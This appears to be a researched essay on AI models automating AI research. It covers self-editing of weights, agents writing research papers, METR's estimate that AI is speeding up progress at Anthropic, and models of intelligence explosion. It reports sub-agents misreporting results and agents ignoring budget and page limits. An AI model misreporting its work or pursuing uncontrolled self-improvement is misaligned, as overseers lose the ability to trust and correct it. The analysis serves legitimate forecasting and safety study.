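In November 2026 several groups tried a more direct route, having a language model change the numbers inside a network (its weights) instead of the code that trains it. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes the first attempt, in which Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Astra could run the small model on batches of practice problems 50 times, but could not train it. It traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers wrote into the network's internal state, and subtracted that pattern from 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%.

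Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. In *Self-WSP* (2026), the small model edited itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights did the same. The table gives the best edit from each, leaving out later rounds that built on an earlier edit.

| Editor | Edited model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
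| GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5 0.8B | MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.5 0.8B | MATH-500 | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Itself | MATH-500 | 7.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Itself | 490 new maths problems | 57.2% | 63.8% |

These edits mostly repaired a fault in the small model, which could already solve many of the problems but rarely finished an answer. Among other changes, Claude's edits made the model's choice of words more random, and Kundu found that the added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, another small model, which rarely repeats itself.

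The result for Astra also depends on how the tester runs the small model. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that with a different length limit and no penalty for repetition, the same edit raised the MATH-500 score only from 16.0% to 18.6%. Under those conditions, an edit of similar size from ordinary training reached 46.8%. So there is little evidence yet that direct editing finds improvements that training would miss. The new finding is that a language model can find a useful edit from so few test runs.

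The 27B model also had trouble finishing its answers. In one session with a short length limit, about 80% were cut off, but 96% of those it finished were correct. Fan and colleagues gave the model access to its own weights, graded answers to practice problems, and a workspace for running Python, but blocked every form of training. The model could test itself up to 20 times before it had to submit an edit or withdraw. Its first successful edit raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, to 58.3%.

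In a later set of eight sessions, software also checked each proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In five sessions, the model chose not to submit its edit. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the 0.5-point gain could be due to chance. Two other sessions, run before these eight, also produced no submission, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

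Every session started from the original weights, so the 63.8% reflects one good edit, not three accumulated ones. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose with each submitted edit, but if the sessions were independent, three gains would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. Recursion would also require the edited model to be a better editor, which the experiment did not test. In *Self-WSP*, the 0.8B model did build on earlier edits, and further rounds took it from 24.7% to 32.2%.

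Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears only in larger models. In their experiment, the 2B model made no edit, while the 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights. The 4B model withdrew its edits, but the 9B model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. However, a 0.8B model succeeded in *Self-WSP*, which counts against a general rule about size. That model chose from a catalogue of its own parts, and the software kept the proposals that worked, so the model probably needed less understanding of what it was changing.

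The 27B model did show some skill at diagnosis. In a separate task, the researchers overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with noise, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model found the damaged part by comparing the largest weight in each part with a typical one, and it capped the extreme values there. It also capped values in 19 undamaged parts. Accuracy returned to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged part would have brought it back to 55.0%.

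### Inventing a method

In the experiments so far, people chose a narrow target and the agent looked for a better score. Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives agents more freedom by asking them to invent a training method. Their methods are compared with a technique that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes, which comes from a 2026 paper the agents had never seen. In October, Owen and Bye (2026) reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

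This is one method, and the researchers who published it may have tried many others that failed. Because researchers choose to publish their successes, matching a published result is a harder test than an average research project. Still, the agents could measure their progress throughout, and 15% is far short of the published result.

### Unpublished research questions

In most research, nobody can score the work until it is nearly finished. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the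 data that a model for tables was designed to handle.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, a separate computing budget and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, and rejected both.

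The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, fixed problems with rented chips and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

The trouble started when the agents hit setbacks with those ideas. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it began turning these failures into a paper arguing that no such detector could work. A few failed attempts don't show that, and Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

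The agents could also consult critics, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over many rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. Unlike the failures in earlier sections, which came from faulty judging, this one came from the solver's inability to make full use of the judge's feedback.

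It is too early to call the copy a good judge, though. Both papers were bad, so a critic that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. In the earlier formula, the test suggests a low f but doesn't estimate t. Without a test on a good paper, nobody can tell whether the copy's verdicts contain enough information to train on.

The agents also managed their resources poorly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to spend the credit. They forgot rules about exploration time, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. But they didn't exaggerate their results. They dropped attractive claims that their experiments failed to support. The researchers found five cases in which the main agent's assistants misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five.

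To test whether the software around the model had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left when it began to test one properly. It made no new contribution and repeated nearly all the earlier failures.

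Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges. The study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check their interpretation. Before the study, their collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so they did not consider rejection certain.

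The August paper includes only one newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and announces further tests with it, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 may be an awkward choice, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Prime Intellect's results show that all three models can improve a training method when the goal is to lower a number, and Owen and Bye's results show that recent models still struggle to invent a training method. Neither study tests whether a model will recognise a dead end and start again. The strongest public models of December, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than all three.

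How much these failures matter depends on how AI progress happens. If it comes mainly from small, measurable gains, agents could contribute a great deal without choosing a good research question. The speedrun offers some evidence that progress happens this way. Since early 2025, contestants have more than halved the training time, and no single contribution saved more than 8%. But the contest also produced Muon, which proved useful on much larger models, while the maintainer thought the agents' adjustments would rarely help outside the contest.

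## Are language models already speeding up the development of their successors?

An agent can speed up the company that uses it without finishing a research project alone. It can write code, watch a training run or find the cause of a crash while a researcher works on something else. Agents could therefore still be speeding up a whole company a lot, even though the papers from the shadow evaluations were rejected. Measuring that effect properly would require knowing how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, and no company has made that comparison. The evidence consists of counts of the work models do, reports from staff, and changes in how fast new models improve.

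### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs, in May 2026. This figure leaves out suggestions that nobody used, but it doesn't measure who decided what to build or how much the code mattered. If a researcher writes 20 lines that define a new training method, and Claude writes 80 lines that load the data and plot the results, Claude's share is 80% even though the new idea is in the researcher's 20 lines. The share also doesn't measure speed, because people may spend the time they save on checking what Claude wrote.

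The company also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher produces. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

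Suppose a researcher spends half the day on coding and half on other work, and every finding needs a fixed amount of both. In the extreme case where coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and produce twice as many findings, which would need only twice as much code. To produce eight times as much code this way, the researcher would have to have been spending seven eighths of the day on coding before.

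So either the extra code now replaces other kinds of work, as when people test an idea they would once have argued about, or much of it adds little. Kwa's assumption about quality rules out the second possibility, but a reader replying to Kwa describes something close to it in product development. Easier coding lets the reader's team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

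By Anthropic's count, Claude also led 26% of the company's model research in September. This figure is more relevant because it measures research instead of code, but it depends on how Anthropic distinguishes leading research from helping with it. Claude's share of the research may also differ from its share of the progress. METR, which studied Anthropic during the same period, concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

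### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most thorough outside study so far of how AI affects the pace of a leading company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes scores for unreleased models, training computation, headcount, lines of code, spending on agents, and the history of improvements in training efficiency.

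METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index has risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at the new rate yields as much progress as about 23 months at the old one, which is why METR says Anthropic made roughly two years of historical progress in one.

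The estimate relies partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own document on Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it adds newer unreleased models.

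Other ways of analysing the scores give different answers. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and suggests that the index jumped once, when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to a new family, Mythos, and has since risen somewhat faster than before. A jump combined with a smaller change in slope fits the data quite well, but a jump alone does not.

| Analysis of the index | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
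|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

The estimate of 1.4 can lie outside the 95% interval, as it does here, because the interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis, not the uncertainty about which method is right. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide than the narrower interval because it allows for such doubts.

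Like most benchmarks, the index mostly uses tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work could be slower. But METR saw evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

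ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

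Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. The redactions therefore justify wide uncertainty rather than a higher estimate.

METR was only partly independent of Anthropic. It took no payment from the company but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that, halfway through the work, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

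Even so, outside access had already led to a correction of the public record once. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to the news report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR believed the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

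### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can speed up for many reasons, such as hiring, buying chips or discovering a better training method. METR is confident that it can rule out faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train models, as a cause. If the compute used for each new model multiplies by the same factor every year, it can keep the index rising along a straight line, but it can't explain why the line became steeper.

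METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI, but says this is substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its earlier level. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, rather than 2. At the ends of METR's range, where the pace rose to 1.3 or 3 times its earlier level, the factor would be about 1.2 or 2.1, respectively.

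nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, based on the separate speedups at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 mentioned earlier. When OpenAI sped up, coding agents were too weak for anybody to credit them with the change. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But this makes its 80% figure harder to explain. If other causes made the trend steeper in 2025 and its slope hasn't changed since, AI can account for most of today's extra speed only if those causes faded while AI's help grew. That could have happened, because the gains from a new training method tend to run out. Alternatively, the trend may still be getting steeper, and METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further. Estimates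 of progress in algorithms would help decide between these possibilities, but they are redacted.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, which excluded only faster growth in training compute, because companies also spend on staff, data, chips for experiments, and agents.

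If a company pays for a million hours of agent work and its research speeds up, an economist could attribute the gain to higher spending and METR could attribute it to AI without contradicting each other. The two explanations conflict only if most of the extra money went on people, data or chips for experiments. METR had figures for headcount and computing, so it could judge this better than outside economists, but readers can't repeat its analysis.

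The evidence from OpenAI is similarly ambiguous. Pachocki says automation played only a lesser part in the 2026 fall in OpenAI's prediction error. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he also credits AI with meaningful input into the design of the latest models. His account concerns a different company and a different measure, so it doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic. But it is a reason not to assume that AI is the main cause wherever progress has accelerated.

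### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express writes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure seems hard to reconcile with the company's overall pace, which has only doubled.

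Part of the answer may be that AI speeds up only some of what has to happen before a better model exists. If AI makes a share s of the original time pass 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/12)

This equals 2 when s is 6/11, or about 55%. For example, a project that used to take 100 days might have involved 55 days of staff work and 45 days of waiting for training runs. A twelvefold speedup cuts the staff work to under five days but doesn't shorten the waiting, so the project now takes about 50 days.

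This example is only illustrative and doesn't measure Anthropic, and nobody has published the true value of s. But the formula shows which improvements matter most.

| Share of the original time that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share goes 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20.0 |

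In the second row, a jump from sixfold to twelvefold personal productivity, like the one Anthropic's staff reported, raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 to 2.0. Even if the AI-assisted work took no time, the speedup would reach only 2.2. Extending AI's help from 55% of the process to 80% would increase it far more. A further rise in self-reported productivity is therefore weak evidence of faster progress unless AI also starts to shorten the rest of the process, for example by designing experiments that need less chip time.

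The formula leaves out diminishing returns. A researcher who can run 12 experiments instead of one will probably run the most promising one first, and so learn less on average from the other 11. People also start doing things they would never have bothered with before. If someone makes 12 charts a day instead of one, the company may need only two of them.

The staff reports may also be wrong. METR treats them as very weak evidence because people answered informal polls on Slack, the workplace chat service, with little effort, and because one person's gain isn't a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had found similar faults in a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR drew on its earlier research showing how hard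 it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A METR (2026) experiment tried to compare software developers' work with and without AI. One developer admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because it would be painful if the study prohibited AI for them. If many developers did this, the comparison would leave out the tasks on which AI helps most and understate how much AI speeds developers up.

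Asking researchers what they would give up to keep AI tools may produce more careful answers than asking how much the tools speed them up. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep access to leading coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. A team of ten that would give up at most four people to keep its agents judges six people with agents to be about as productive as ten without. This implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is far below the twelvefold gain at Anthropic and close to the effect of AI implied by METR's estimates. The match with METR's estimates may be a coincidence, since these are hypothetical choices at another company, and a team's output doesn't grow in exact proportion to its size.

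### What agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more detailed evidence about ordinary research tasks than Anthropic has. In September, OpenAI reported that agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. In May, agents had still worked fewer hours in total than people. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown considerably. Staff were asking for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

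These figures measure the agents' activity, much of which needed human supervision. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

According to OpenAI's November update, the success rate of agents working on their own doubled between March and October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looked finished often contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

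Naam's case against the benchmarks rests on OpenAI's data and on similar data that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He puts the task length for 80% success at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the raw data would give because he allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on capability indexes and METR's benchmark are 33 times as high as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as high as his figure for Google.

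Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, whereas a specialist might finish it up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, gaps of about threefold and fourfold would remain, which would still be a substantial exaggeration but not enough to make the benchmarks worthless.

The choice of 80% also matters, because task length grows much more slowly at that success rate than at 50%. When METR's horizon curve is fitted roughly to OpenAI's two success rates, the task length with a 50% chance of success rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. At 80%, it rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it, and their close match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck. But they agree with his finding that reliability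 inside OpenAI has improved much more slowly than forecasters expected.

Both results can be true because success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer. An agent can fail because a task is difficult, but also because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke. Those problems affect short tasks too, so a model that completes half of all two-hour tasks may fail at 20-minute ones more often than it would if difficulty were the only cause. Better models may therefore complete many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

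Naam's figures don't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, because they concern how long agents can work reliably on their own, while METR's estimate concerns how fast a company of people and agents produces better models. An unreliable agent can still save time if its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent gets it right 46% of the time. If the researcher needs half an hour to give instructions and check the result, and does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. The agent saves almost 30% of the researcher's time, even though its success rate is far below 80%.

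But if instructing the agent and checking its work take more than about 1 hour 23 minutes, the researcher would do better to work alone. The value of today's agents therefore depends heavily on how easily people can check their work. This may explain why researchers benefit from having agents monitor training runs, where a false alarm is usually quick to dismiss. By contrast, a hidden fault in the code that runs a model can waste days.

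OpenAI's and Google's data make it implausible that agents already do most kinds of research dependably without help. That doesn't refute METR's study, because METR makes no such claim. Its interviews suggested that people work faster with AI assistance. The data can't show whether that assistance doubled progress at Anthropic, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published an estimate of how fast it would progress without agents.

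Success rates inside a company can also understate how quickly agents improve, because researchers hand over more demanding work as they come to trust their agents. OpenAI saw this happen between January and August. A task delegated in October may be harder to specify or check than one delegated in March, even if both would take a person three hours. Benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping the tasks fixed, but they then leave out the new kinds of work that people delegate once agents get better.

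## What do these trends allow one to forecast?

Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. Companies have added chips and staff every year, and gains that depend on this growth would slow if it stopped. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems could keep it going without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The paper considers a feedback loop through AI research, not a model training on its own text.

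Forecasting such an acceleration from today's trends requires several assumptions. More capable models must contribute to research, and that research must improve the next models enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Other inputs, such as chips for experiments, must not hold the work back. The abilities benchmarks measure must also be the ones research needs. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but progress can still slow down if each improvement takes far more effort than the last.

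### The feedback model

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2025, gives a simple illustration. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of systems keeps doubling.

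Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, so in the model infinitely many of them happen in eight months. In reality, physical limits would end the process, but nobody knows how far away they are.

The general version relates software quality A to E, all the research effort so far:

A = E^r

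Here r is the return to research effort, the number of times quality doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. To double A, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles the effort available each month. The length of each doubling, compared with the previous one, is therefore

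2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next two take 4.2 and 3 months, because each takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so the next two take 12 and 24 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months.

An r below 1 could still bring great change for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 32-fold in ten months before the slowdown became obvious.

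### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates and adds a new one. The earlier estimates include work on computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Eth and Davidson rely on an analysis by Epoch AI.

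| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

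Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges extend below it, and small differences between estimates matter a great deal. Using Ho and Whitfill's central figures, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months of full automation, if nothing else got in the way.

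That calculation assumes, as the estimates imply, that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because people who work in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the simpler formula above gives about 23 months instead of 17.

The data behind r are poor. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort partly by counting papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill instead use the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing, they get an r of about 1 for language models, roughly half the estimate from papers. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's work objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

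Another problem is that most estimates track the computing needed to train a model, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. The estimates also come from years when computing grew very quickly, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help mainly in large training runs. If computing stopped growing, r could therefore turn out lower than the historical data suggest.

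Tadepalli uses running costs where possible and finds that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which puts r barely above 1. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the result does depend heavily on efficiency growth. The share was 0% in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten.

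### Is the loop strong enough yet?

All the models above except Tadepalli's start from full automation, which hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each gain in capability adds to research effort today. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency has come with a rise of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, a 6.5-point rise must also increase research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

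Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the self-improvement loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

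Newer reports from Anthropic's staff come closer to the threshold. If research effort grew 15% with each point on the index, it would double over five points, which takes about four months at the index's recent pace. The staff's estimate of their own productivity did double within a few months, to twelvefold. But METR gives such polls very little weight, and doubling each person's output doesn't double research effort if the number of chips stays the same.

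### What could hold the loop back

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas. If better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, a fixed stock of chips is no great obstacle, but if every idea needs its own large run, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and found that the answer depends on how experiments are modeled. In their main model, researchers and computing are strong substitutes. When they assume that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips.

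Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, where computing accounts for two thirds of research input. Doubling only the number of researchers then raises total effort by just 26%, and the effective r falls to a third of its estimated value, which would put every central estimate in the table below 1. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. This helps only if small experiments predict what will work in large models. They sometimes do, but nobody knows how far that extends.

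Some steps also take time no matter how many chips a company has. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another. Companies could partly avoid this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after pre-training.

The need for people to choose research directions may be a tighter limit. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks in AI research, the formula from the previous section caps the speedup at ten times. If more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, as in Tadepalli's main case, the cap is about 370 times. The limit therefore depends on whether running many experiments can make up for a poor choice of question. It could not in the shadow evaluations, where the agents ran hundreds of experiments and still pursued the wrong ideas.

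Data could also run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and code, within the limits seen in closed training loops. AI research is also fairly well suited to this, because an agent can change a program, run it and see the result. It is harder in biology, where many answers come from slow and noisy experiments.

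Finally, easy improvements run out. Removing duplicated text from a training set helps only once. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Estimates of r include the average effect of such limits in the past, but AI may speed up mainly the kinds of work with little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

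METR looked for limits like these at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the analysis, but according to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold back further progress in the next 12 months. It also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

### Forecasts with dates

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark's *Automating AI Research* relies mainly on benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run 52 times as fast, while a person would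 need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But on a test of improving small models after pre-training, the best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions made by professional researchers.

Clark concedes that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not have to, because most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. When Clark wrote, one of the better signs of creativity came from a Gemini model. It was given about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians involved found interesting. The results of October and November go far beyond that, so this part of the case is now stronger.

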